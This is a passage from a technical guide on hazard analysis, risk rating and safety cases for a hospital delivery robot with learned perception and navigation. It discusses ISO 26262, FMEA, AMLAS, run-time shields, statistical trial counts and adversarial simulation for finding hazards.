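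The team should rate the harm to the most vulnerable person who could realistically be there. A collision that bruises a porter might break a patient's hip, so the trolley row is serious on a ward.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

What to fix first depends on exposure and controllability as well as severity. In ISO 26262, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm, and controllability is how easily someone could still prevent that harm. The standard combines the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Sphinx-Needs' *HARA*, a sample analysis of an automated vehicle's steering, brakes and drive, gives level D to a vehicle that leaves its intended path, based on the highest severity (S3), the highest exposure (E4) and the lowest controllability (C3).

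The analyst assumes that a component has failed and rates what follows, so none of the three ratings is the probability of that failure. This approach suits a learned component whose failure rate nobody knows. The sample excludes perception failures and assumes that the planned path is correct, but a table for the delivery robot has to cover both perception and planning faults.

Controllability also needs a new meaning, because the delivery robot has no driver. Here it should mean whether the person in the robot's path could get away, which a porter might manage but a patient on a walking frame could not.

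Exposure ratings are easy to distort, even by accident. Suppose a team rates the trolley row S2 and C3. The robot passes parked trolleys on every delivery, which suggests E4 and gives level C. But people rarely step out at the wrong moment, which suggests E2 and gives the same hazard only level A. Splitting a situation into ever narrower ones can make every row look unimportant, so the team should define its situations before it rates them.

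### The risk matrix

A risk matrix uses only severity and likelihood. Here is an illustrative one for the delivery robot, in which likelihood means how often the harm occurs.

| Severity | Rare: less than once in ten years | Occasional: once in ten years to once a year | Frequent: more than once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious | Medium | High | High |
| Fatal | High | High | High |

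It is quick to use, and nurses and porters can discuss it without training. Its weakness is the likelihood column, because changing a serious injury from "occasional" to "rare" lowers the risk from high to medium.

### The risk priority number

FMEA traditionally scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. A high detection score means checks are unlikely to catch the problem in time. These two example rows show what can go wrong.

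| Row | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot unlocks a drawer for a child, who takes the tablets and dies | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| The robot brakes hard for a coat on a hook, and a porter bruises a shin | 3 | 6 | 3 | 54 |

A team that acted only on scores above 100 would ignore both rows, including the one in which a child dies. The problem comes from multiplying scores that are only ranks. A 9 is not three times as bad as a 3, so the product has no clear meaning. Fifteen combinations of scores give a product of 54, with severities ranging from 1 to 9.

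If a team uses the same test results to justify both a low occurrence score and a low detection score for a learned component, it counts one piece of evidence twice.

The car industry has moved away from the risk priority number. SAE International played down fixed thresholds in the 2009 edition of its FMEA standard. In 2019, the US and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the number with an "action priority", according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own standard. Teams look up the three scores in a table that gives a high, medium or low priority. Severity counts most, followed by occurrence and then detection, according to Quality Digest. For a high priority, the team must either recommend an action or document why the existing controls are acceptable, as described in Relyence's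 *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*.

Quality Digest also notes that under the older practice, any severity of 9 or 10 needed attention whatever the total. That rule is worth keeping alongside action priority, because action priority still depends partly on the occurrence score, which is the least reliable of the three scores for a learned component. The matrix above applies the same rule, since every fatal row is rated high.

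### Where a likelihood can come from

Engineers have an established way to estimate the failure rate of a mechanical part. Ding and colleagues describe how to do this for the switches in a conventional emergency stop, using the number of operations a switch typically survives, the share of its failures that are dangerous, and how long it will be in use. This method does not apply to a person detector, because a person detector does not wear out.

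Developers usually have an error rate from a test set. Suppose the detector misses 1% of the people in its test images. If people are in view for two hours a day, the detector processes 72,000 images of them and misses them in about 720. Almost all of these misses are harmless, because the person is far away or the detector finds them in the next image. The rate of harm depends on several other factors, each of which the team has to estimate for the situation in the row.

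| Factor | Illustrative value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out within 1 m of the robot | 50 times a year | Video from a fixed corridor camera |
| The detector has missed them throughout the approach | 20% | Continuous recordings of half-hidden people |
| They do not get out of the way | 20% | Near-miss reports and observation on the ward |
| The collision causes a serious injury | 10% | Crash tests and hospital records of falls |

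Multiplying these figures gives 0.2 serious injuries a year, or one every five years. The trolley row is therefore "serious, occasional", which is a high risk in the matrix. If the team had used the 1% from the test set instead of the 20% for half-hidden people, it would have got one injury a century and a medium rating. The 1% is an average that includes many people standing in plain view, while the row covers people behind trolleys, whom the detector tends to miss in consecutive images.

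Each factor must also be conditional on the ones before it. Patients who cannot step back in time are also more likely to break a bone when the robot hits them, so using averages over everyone in the corridor would understate the row's risk.

The estimates for the third and fourth factors are the weakest in this example, because they depend on how people react and whether they fall. Data from the robot's own operation would help, but only if the hospital records near misses as well as injuries. A manufacturer may have figures from other hospitals, which are useful if the trolleys, patients and software version are similar. Experts can estimate what the data don't cover, provided the team records a range and the reasons for it.

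### When no figure is defensible

Sometimes the range of plausible failure rates covers every column of the matrix. Writing "rare" because nobody has seen the failure yet would then be a guess. Trials without a failure can put an upper limit on the rate, but setting a low limit takes a great many trials.

The safest alternative is to assume that the learned component fails whenever the situation arises, and to rate the row on severity and exposure. This follows the logic of ISO 26262 and STPA's practice of assuming the worst case. The assumption overstates the risk from a good detector, but it prevents analysts from closing a row based on an unsupported number.

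The team can then reduce the risk with parts whose failure rates it can establish. Ding and colleagues, for example, relied on the light curtain outside their humanoid to detect people. The robot also had its own laser-based function for stopping at obstacles, which they kept running as an extra precaution but did not count in the safety assessment because nobody had established how reliable it was.

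According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2 sets the default reliability of a protective stop at performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Designers can choose a different level if they do a more thorough risk assessment. Level d would suit the delivery robot's laser-triggered brakes, although the robot is outside the standard's scope.

The trolley row could rate the harm as serious and the risk as high. It would give no probability that the detector misses someone, and would instead assume that it misses anyone half hidden. The team can lower the rating once the robot has both the speed cap and brakes that the laser scanner triggers directly. With the brakes alone, the robot would still hit, at 0.4 m/s, someone who stepped out 1.0 m ahead, even on a dry floor with no delay beyond the usual 0.3 s.

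## Turning rows into requirements, tests and a safety case

The trolley row lists causes and countermeasures, but the team can't test "slow down beside trolleys" until it has decided how slow, how close and on what floor. Following the SACE guidance, the team turns such rows into requirements on the whole robot, divides them among its parts and collects evidence that each part meets its requirements. That evidence goes into the safety case, the argument that the robot is safe enough for its use in this hospital.

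### A requirement on the whole robot

Hawkins and colleagues want the top-level requirements to describe behaviour that is visible from outside, without naming a component. They recommend a fixed sentence pattern in which "while" introduces a state, "when" a triggering event and "if ... then" a failure. The trolley row could lead to two requirements (all figures for the delivery robot in this section are illustrative):

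- R1: While the robot is within 0.6 m of an object that could hide a person, it shall travel at no more than 0.5 m/s.
- R2: While the robot is within 0.6 m of such an object, when a person steps into its path at least 0.6 m ahead, it shall stop without touching them.

The words "could hide a person" need a definition that the robot can apply. The definition can't use height, because the laser scanner measures only at 20 cm above the floor and can't distinguish a trolley from a low crate. The team could instead count any object at least 30 cm wide that is not on the stored map. The robot will then slow down for crates too, which takes a little more time. Doorways also hide people, but they are on the map, so the team has to mark them separately.

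R2 does not protect someone who steps out 0.3 m ahead. The team has to record this remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. SACE requires a definition of "sufficiently safe" but leaves it to others to supply one, and this is difficult even for self-driving cars. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three ways of comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, none of which won a majority.

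### Dividing the requirement among the parts

At 0.5 m/s, the robot has 60 cm to detect the person, decide to stop and brake. The team can divide that distance among these three steps, assuming a freshly mopped floor.

| Part | Requirement | Distance used |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Report the person within 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| Navigation policy | Choose a speed of zero within 0.1 s of the report | 5 cm |
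| Motor controller and brakes | Start braking within 0.1 s, then slow by at least 0.6 m/s² | 5 cm + 21 cm |
| Total | | 56 cm |

Braking alone would take 1.2 m from full speed on this floor, so R2 depends on R1. The policy learned to pass trolleys at full speed, so the team can either retrain it or add a speed limiter, a short hand-written program between the policy and the motor controller. The limiter is easier to check because it has a specification. It has to start slowing the robot about 1.6 m before the trolley, because R1 applies from 0.6 m away and slowing from 1.2 m/s to 0.5 m/s takes another 1 m.

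Hawkins and colleagues insist that a team explain why the lower-level requirements together satisfy the higher one, because linking them in a database doesn't show that they do. Here the distances provide that explanation, and the team can also use them to adjust the requirements. If a supplier's detector needs 0.7 s, the total distance rises to 66 cm, which breaks R2, but lowering the speed cap to 0.45 m/s brings it back to about 57 cm.

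### When a sensor degrades or the ward changes

A reduced operating domain is a smaller set of conditions in which the robot may keep working after something goes wrong. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a passenger shuttle loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. The delivery robot could have a similar rule: "If one camera fails, then the robot shall travel at no more than 0.3 m/s, stay out of the ward corridors and return to the pharmacy." A robot already in a ward corridor needs a different rule, such as waiting beside the wall for a technician.

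Handing control to a person is a poor substitute. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. The delivery robot would travel 17.5 m in that time, even at the capped speed. A remote operator could choose where to park it, but could not take over fast enough to avoid hitting someone who stepped out from behind a trolley.

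The robot also has to recognise when it has left its operational domain. It may need an indirect measurement, like the car in the guidance that treats its fast wiper setting as a sign of too much rain. The delivery robot can use its cameras to detect that the corridor lights have failed. If a lamp flickers, the robot should stay stopped for a minimum time instead of repeatedly starting and stopping. It cannot measure the height of linen trolleys, so the only safeguard against tall ones is the hospital's promise not to buy them, which the safety case has to list as an assumption.

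### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks a robot's behaviour against set limits while the robot is working. The speed limiter, for example, overrides the policy whenever the chosen speed is too high. Researchers call a monitor that corrects a learned policy a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a test with a simulated car learning to drive round a block. The car learned faster with a shield and never crashed, whereas without one it was still crashing at the end of training.

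That shield used the car's exact position, supplied by the simulator, to calculate which walls were near. A shield on the delivery robot would have to use real sensors, and if it used only the person detector's output, it would miss the same people the policy misses. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the monitor to be independent of what it monitors, although the two may share inputs.

Regulators also care about this independence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and aviation. Participants expected evidence that included tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent. The delivery robot would not quite pass such tests. Its laser-triggered brakes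 bypass both networks, but the scanner that triggers them also feeds the policy, so a smear on the scanner's window could blind the brakes and the policy together. A separate scanner for the brakes would solve this problem, and a check for a dirty window would at least detect the smear.

Monitors can also track slow changes. The most useful figure for the trolley row is how often the laser scanner triggers the brakes before the detector has reported anyone. Each of these events may be a person the detector missed, which the team can learn about without anyone getting hurt. If the hospital bought tall trolleys after all, this count would probably rise within days.

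### Repeating the analysis after a change

Countermeasures can create hazards, so Hawkins and colleagues require a new failure analysis whenever a countermeasure changes the design. The changes made for the trolley row would add at least these entries to the table.

| Change | New deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The laser scanner triggers the brakes | The robot stops hard for a curtain blowing across its path | A porter walking behind it bruises a shin |
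| The team relies on the laser scanner to find people | The beam passes above the outstretched arm of a patient lying on the floor | The robot runs over the hand |
| The limiter slows the robot beside trolleys | The robot takes longer to clear a corridor full of trolleys | It delays a resuscitation team |
| The developers retrain the detector on half-hidden people | It now misses some people it used to find | The robot hits a visitor in plain view |

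The last entry is the easiest to overlook, because the team made the change to improve safety, and the average score may well have risen.

### AMLAS and the person detector

SACE stops at the learned component. Its companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), also from the University of York, covers that component in six stages, shown here for the person detector.

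| Stage | What the team does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes over the component's requirement from the analysis of the whole robot | Report a person within 0.5 s of their stepping out |
| 2. Requirements | Restates it in terms that developers can measure | Find the person in at least one of the first five images |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data for training, internal testing and verification | Include people half behind trolleys, by day and by night |
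| 4. Learning | Trains candidate networks, tests them and records the reasons for each choice | Prefer the network with the shortest runs of misses |
| 5. Verification | Tests the chosen network on data that its developers have not seen | Use recordings from another ward |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the network inside the robot and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests on the robot's own computer |

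A team usually repeats some stages. For example, if it finds during verification that the model performs poorly in dim light, it may have to collect more data and retrain.

A requirement's meaning is most easily lost in the second stage. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The detector must find a sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images, and place signs within 1.2 m of their true position. The paper then replaces all three requirements with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This score combines missed, false and badly placed detections.

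A combined score is convenient for developers, but it lets fewer false alarms make up for more missed signs. It also sets no limit on how many images in a row the detector may miss. Paterson and colleagues do say the team must show that the score guarantees the three original requirements. For the delivery robot, it would be simpler to keep the requirement about the first five images and test it directly.

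Data requirements cover relevance to the place of use, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) show why the last two matter in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Men made up 93.6% of the patients whose data trained one model for detecting acute kidney failure, although hospitals would use it for women too. In another study, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled disagreements about the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

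Verification data should contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than the robot will normally meet. The developers must not see this data, or they may tune the network to pass the tests. The tests also need repeating on the final hardware, because developers often compress a network to fit a small computer, which can make it less accurate.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to systems including pedestrian braking, wildfire alerts and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These cases show that teams can use the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it, and the open questions they list include how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements.

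### AMLAS-RL, a worked case

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples, so it suits the detector better than the navigation policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies that learn by trial and error. The main change is in the third stage, which produces plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of data sets, because such a policy generates its own data as it acts. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

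The example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It must reach a destination while avoiding one obstacle and spending as little time as possible in eight unsafe zones, which could damage its load. Everything starts in a random position. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of each wheel. The vehicle has 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

A HAZOP study found that about 20 steps in unsafe zones, added up over a mission, put the load at substantial risk. Collisions matter because retrieving a damaged vehicle endangers the people who do it. The team set three requirements:

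- The vehicle reaches its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

The developers planned 500 training runs. They rewarded the vehicle for getting closer to the destination and deducted 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. They then ran 1,000 internal trials and passed the policy to the verification team, which ran 500 general trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

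The verification team also used model checking, which calculates the probability of an outcome from a simplified mathematical model. To build the model, the team ran 5,000 more trials and grouped the situations by the state of the mission, the remaining energy and the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. It used these trials to estimate how likely the vehicle was to move from one group to another.

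| | Requirement | Internal trials | General trials | Trials near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | Limit of 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle meets the requirements in the general trials and the model checking, but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle. They advise returning to the third stage to reconsider the plans. The case is a good argument for targeted tests, since the vehicle would have passed on the general results alone.

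### What those trials establish

The 304 successes in 500 general trials don't establish that the system meets the required 60% success rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56.5% to 65.1%. If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 14,000 trials to show that it exceeds 60%, which may be feasible in a simulator.

The same applies to the failure near the obstacle. The interval around 57.6% in 250 trials runs from about 51% to 64%, which includes 60%. Even the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Sending the policy back was still the right decision, because the developers have to show that it meets the requirement.

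The figures for the unsafe zones have a different problem: the requirement limits each mission, but the table gives averages. If half the missions spent 1 step in unsafe zones and the other half spent 30, the average would be 15.5, about the same as in the general trials, yet half the missions would break the 20-step limit. Missions that end early in a collision also lower the average. An average of 23.48 does prove that at least some missions exceeded the limit. To test the requirement properly, the team should report the share of missions that exceeded it.

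The collision result is the strongest. For 27 collisions in 500 general trials, the interval for the collision rate is roughly 4% to 8%, below the permitted 10%. Near the obstacle, the interval is about 5% to 12%, so the third requirement remains unproven there too.

Model checking leaves these questions open. Its calculation is exact, but it uses probabilities estimated from a sample of trials. The simplified model also omits the vehicle's heading and distance from the destination, so it can treat a vehicle about to arrive and one driving the wrong way as being in the same situation.

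The paper also probably contains a misprint. It defines code 2 as a collision and code 3 as arrival, but the formulas given to the model checker swap them. Read literally, the formulas require a collision in at least 60% of missions, and the published results make sense only if the codes are used as defined. The internal collision rate of 7.56% is also odd, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.

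A hospital could not adopt these requirements as they stand. Apart from the collisions, about a third of the general trials ended without the vehicle reaching its destination, presumably because it ran out of energy. A delivery robot that did this would regularly block corridors.

### How many trials without a failure

For the trolley row, the team hopes to see no collisions in its tests. If the robot fails in a share p of encounters, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p once this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/p failure-free trials.

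The last column uses the earlier estimates for the ward, which give one serious injury a year (50 × 20% × 10%) if the robot never stops in time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Serious injuries at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | One in 10 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | One in 100 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | One in 1,000 years |

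The team should set the number of trials and permitted failures before testing starts. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep testing after a failure until the results look good again.

The trials also have to resemble the encounters on the ward, so the team needs to vary the floor, the lighting, the person's posture and the distance at which the person steps out. Running the same dummy out from behind the same trolley 299 times supports a claim only about that dummy and trolley. If the team tests only distances of 0.6 m or more, it has to count closer encounters as failures when it estimates injuries.

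Simulation makes it practical to run 3,000 trials, but the result directly applies only to the simulator. Hawkins and colleagues require a justification that the simulator is realistic enough to support the claim. A sensible compromise is to search for difficult cases in simulation and repeat a sample of them with the real robot.

Any change to the detector, the policy or the brakes weakens the claim, because the earlier trials tested a different robot. A manufacturer that updates its networks every month will struggle to run 299 physical trials each time. This is a strong practical reason to rely on the limiter and the laser-triggered brakes, which change less often.

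### Two other approaches

Sivakumar and others (2024) wrote a safety case for a component of the QCar, a small self-driving car that Quanser makes for teaching and research. The component had learned by trial and error. According to Imrie and colleagues, the safety case covered the hazard analysis, the requirements on the component and the validation of its deployment. Sivakumar's team applied only three stages of AMLAS, after the component was finished.

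Most hospitals will be in a similar position, because they buy robots whose networks already exist. A safety case written afterwards can still set requirements and test them, but it can't change how the developers chose the reward or the training situations. The QCar work has the advantage of a physical vehicle. The AMLAS-RL example exists only in simulation, though Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat it with a real robot.

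Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worry that a conventional safety case encourages its writers to confirm what they already believe. Their framework, SAFE-RL, therefore uses 17 questions, grouped under readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and requires evidence for each answer. One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike those in its training.

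Three practitioners tried the framework, two on small drones and one on small ground vehicles. For the question about unfamiliar situations, one described a measure of how far new observations lie from the training data. Another admitted they had no complete answer and assumed that the drone already had "some sort of anomaly detection". The published table marks both answers with a tick. Questions are a good way to expose such gaps, but only if someone independent judges the answers. All three practitioners had helped to develop the framework, and two were among the paper's authors.

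### A safety case for the trolley row

Safety engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A table can hold the same content for a single row of the hazard table. The right-hand column lists what would make each claim false, in the sceptical spirit of SAFE-RL.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
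| R1 and R2 reduce the risk enough | Stopping distances; corridor video showing how far ahead people step out | People step out closer than 0.6 m more often than the video suggests |
| The robot keeps to 0.5 m/s beside trolleys | Code review and tests of the limiter | Someone adds a trolley that is always parked in the same place to the stored map |
| The detector finds people within five images | Verification on recordings from another ward | The recordings contain few people in wheelchairs |
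| The robot stops in time | 299 varied trials with dummies and no contact | The manufacturer has since updated the policy |
| The team will notice if conditions change | Weekly count of laser stops before a detection | Nobody has the job of reading the count |

If the team can't rule out an entry in the last column, it has to collect more evidence or narrow the claim. For example, it could approve the robot for three wards and leave out the fourth, where most of the patients use wheelchairs.

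### What standards and the law require

No current standard prescribes a hazard table in this form, but the main ones require the work that goes into one. ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, requires a risk assessment that covers the robot's tasks and foreseeable misuse, followed by checks that the protective measures work. The standard does not cover hospital delivery robots.

ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Until it is finished, the maker of a walking robot has to justify its own definition of a safe stop, as the Siemens team did for its humanoid.

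In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation of 2023 is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to identify a machine's hazards and to estimate and reduce the risks before selling it. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour develops. If such a machine also works with some autonomy, its control system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

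The regulation is strictest about machine learning that performs a safety function. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the manufacturer must involve an independent body in certifying it. It is debatable whether this applies to a network that stays fixed after release, like the delivery robot's detector. The manufacturer can largely avoid the question by assigning the safety function to the limiter and the laser-triggered brakes, provided the safety case does not rely on the detector to prevent collisions. As R2 is divided above, the safety case still relies on the detector, so the team would have to rewrite R2 to require that the robot stop in time even if the detector reports nobody.

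## Checking the table for missing and wrong rows

The safety case depends on the hazard table, so a hazard without a row gets no requirement and no test. Wrong rows are easier to deal with than missing ones because they can be tested. If a row lists wheel slip on a freshly mopped floor, for example, a technician can mop the floor and drive the robot across it.

### Why no table can be shown complete

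A team cannot prove that a hazard table is complete, because that would require comparing it with a full list of the robot's hazards, and no such list exists. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that nobody can verify completeness before a system goes into service, because people discover new kinds of failure only through incidents, often years after the design is final. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, write that the available methods can find hazards but cannot guarantee that a system is safe. They describe a trade-off in which a detailed simulation has too many possible courses of events to try them all, while a model simple enough to check completely may omit the detail that causes the harm.

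The car standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether engineers know about them. A good check moves some scenarios from "unknown and unsafe" to "known and unsafe", but nobody can count the ones that remain unknown.

### Independent review and field reports

Reviewers are most useful if they write their own rows from the use-case description before they read the table. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system, and considers this disagreement legitimate. The disagreement also provides a rough way to estimate what everyone missed.

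Suppose team A finds *a* hazards, team B finds *b*, and *m* hazards are on both lists. Team B found *m/a* of team A's hazards. If it found the same share of all hazards, the total is *b* ÷ (*m/a*), or *ab/m*. Here is the calculation for two teams that found 30 and 24 hazards (all figures are illustrative).

| Hazards on both lists | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
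| 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| 15 | 39 | 48 | 9 |

The two lines could describe the same pair of lists and differ only in whether someone counts "hits a person outside the lift" and "catches a walking frame outside the lift" as one hazard or two.

The formula also assumes, wrongly, that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A learned component makes this worse, because the teams may have the same gaps in their knowledge of what it learned. If neither knows that the training labels left out half-hidden people, both will omit that cause and their lists will still match. The estimate is best treated as a minimum. To save time, the second team can analyse just one of the delivery robot's six use cases.

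The team can check the table against field reports, which don't depend on anyone's imagination. For each collision, near miss and unexplained stop, the team looks for the row that describes it. If 20 consecutive events all have a matching row, the team can be 95% confident that at least 86% of such events do, by the same calculation as for failure-free trials. This result is weak evidence about rare, severe events, which may not occur in the first 20. A single event without a matching row proves that the table was missing something. Siddique notes that companies usually keep incident databases closed because of liability and intellectual property, so a hospital may have only its own events to check.

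### Two methods on one mammography workflow

Stefanakos and colleagues' analysis of the mammography robot is an example of using a second method. They first described the examination as a workflow of 18 actions and checks, from starting the system to releasing the patient. They then applied SHARD to each one with the help of radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts. This produced 77 deviations, 33 of which they rated as high hazards.

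They then used STPA to identify 35 unsafe actions by the radiographer or the patient. They also listed seven common user errors that could occur at any stage, such as misreading a status indicator or trusting the automation too much.

The project had started with 19 requirements. The two analyses changed all of them and added eight more.

| | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing requirements refined | 10 | 4 | 5 |
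| Requirements added | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Example of an added requirement | After a fault, the arms move to a safe posture with low force | The system shows whether it or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage | The X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms |

The three requirements that only STPA added all concern what people understand. One is in the table. The other two are that the system must show when an automated decision is only provisional, and that patients must acknowledge critical instructions. Only SHARD added the requirements for a minimum pause after a change of posture and for preventing any single user action from starting a safety-critical step.

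Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that combining STPA and SHARD revealed hazards that either method alone would probably have missed. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because they deliberately applied STPA only to people's actions and left technical faults to SHARD. To find out what each method misses, they would have had to run both in full on the whole workflow.

Some events appear in both analyses, such as an X-ray taken before the patient is still. The SHARD analysis lists a failed interlock or a wrong readiness signal as the cause, and the STPA analysis lists a rushed radiographer. The second method therefore added a new cause for a deviation the team had already identified.

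### Hazards with no failed component

The study's main finding is that many hazards came from bad timing and misread system states, even when every component was working. For example, the radiographer may accept the detected posture while the patient is still settling into position. The robot then plans a movement from a posture the patient no longer has. In another case, a patient who thinks the examination is over moves before the robot's arms have returned to rest.

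The team rated seven of the 12 "early" deviations in the SHARD table as high hazard, but only two of the 14 "late" ones. Most late actions would be just an annoyance, but in those two the robot was slow to detect a fault or to obey a request to stop.

This study cannot establish what share of hazards involves no failure. The STPA part covered only people's actions, so it was very unlikely to find broken parts. The analysis also describes a planned workflow, and nobody has yet checked it against a robot in clinical use.

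The delivery robot has similar hazards. Suppose it pauses in the corridor to let a bed pass. A nurse, thinking it has arrived, reaches for a drawer, and the robot drives off. A light that distinguishes "waiting" from "arrived" would help, but a team that searched only for component failures would have no reason to add one.

### How well methods and analysts agree

Controlled comparisons that report overlap are hard to find. In the 2016 experiment, people using STPA were on average 12% more effective than people using FMEA, but that average does not show whether the two groups missed the same hazards.

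In Guiochet's trial on the walking frame, the use-case conditions yielded 14 hazards and the messages 13. Together they gave 16 distinct hazards, so 11 were in both sets. The formula above gives a rough estimate of 14 × 13 ÷ 11, or about 16.5 hazards in total, which suggests that almost none were missing. But the same analyst worked through both sets, which makes the estimate too low.

For *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries. This is probably close to the best a team can expect, because the engineers had trained on shared definitions and were reviewing existing analyses of a single malfunction, unwanted drive force. Two teams starting with a blank table would have much more room to differ.

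These results carry over reasonably well to the delivery robot's drawers, brakes and lift doors, whose intended behaviour engineers can write down. They apply much less to the detector and the navigation policy. Two teams could agree on 90% of the rows and both be wrong about how the detector responds to a patient in a wheelchair, because that depends on training data neither team has examined. For rows about the detector and the navigation policy, a set of recordings from the ward is more useful than a second team's analysis.

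### Simulated workers who behave awkwardly

Analysts can also use a computer to search for hazards. In the 2021 study, Huck and colleagues placed a virtual worker in simulated factory workplaces and rewarded it for getting into danger. The worker could combine six ways of walking with six upper-body positions, giving 36 possible actions. Each attempt had up to eight actions of 0.2 seconds each, so a full 1.6-second attempt had 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences.

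The program therefore used a tree search, which spends more attempts on sequences that begin promisingly while still trying new ones. At each step, it also checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot. An attempt succeeded if the worker touched the robot while the robot was moving fast enough to exceed the ISO/TS 15066 force limits.

People who had not developed the method built six workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. In one, a pressure-sensitive mat stopped the robot when someone stood in front of it, but a worker could walk around the mat and reach in behind the fence. In another, two robots had separate laser scanner zones, so a worker could stand in one robot's zone and reach the other robot while it was still running.

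Each search had ten runs per workplace and up to 320 attempts per run. The guided search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs, and a random search missed it in 7. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the miss rates alone are not conclusive. But the guided search also needed fewer attempts on average in all six workplaces. In its one miss, it settled on a collision too mild to count instead of finding the worse one.

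The random search did surprisingly well, which suggests that the flaws were not very hard to find. The flaws were in fences, mats and speed settings, not in learned components. Huck and colleagues expect the approach to suit neural networks because it needs no knowledge of the robot's inner workings, but they did not test this in the study. A person still has to decide whether each collision could really happen.

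### Reinforcement learning against a mobile robot

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tried a similar idea on a robot that carries parts around a car factory, which is much more like the delivery robot. They connected its control software to a simulator, where a virtual worker learned by trial and error to cause collisions by choosing its walking speed, up to 1.5 m/s, and its turning rate. Walking into a stationary robot, or into the back of a moving one, did not count.

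The worker and the robot started at right angles, face to face, or with the robot behind the worker. The robot had no safety scanner, one with a range of 1.25 m, or one with a range of 2 m. For each of the nine combinations, the researchers ran a random search and two versions of the learning search three times each, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 attempts each.

The better version of the learning search found more collisions than the random search in 24 of 27 comparisons, and the other version did so in 19. A thousand similar collisions make only one row in a hazard table, so variety matters more than quantity. The researchers sorted the collisions into nine types, or eight where the robot had no scanner. The totals below add up the types found in each of the nine situations.

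| Search | Types found, out of a possible 78 |
|---|---|
| Learning, rewarded for the most dangerous moment | 62 |
| Learning, rewarded for danger added up over time | 61 |
| Random | 59 |

By this measure, the learning search was barely better than chance.

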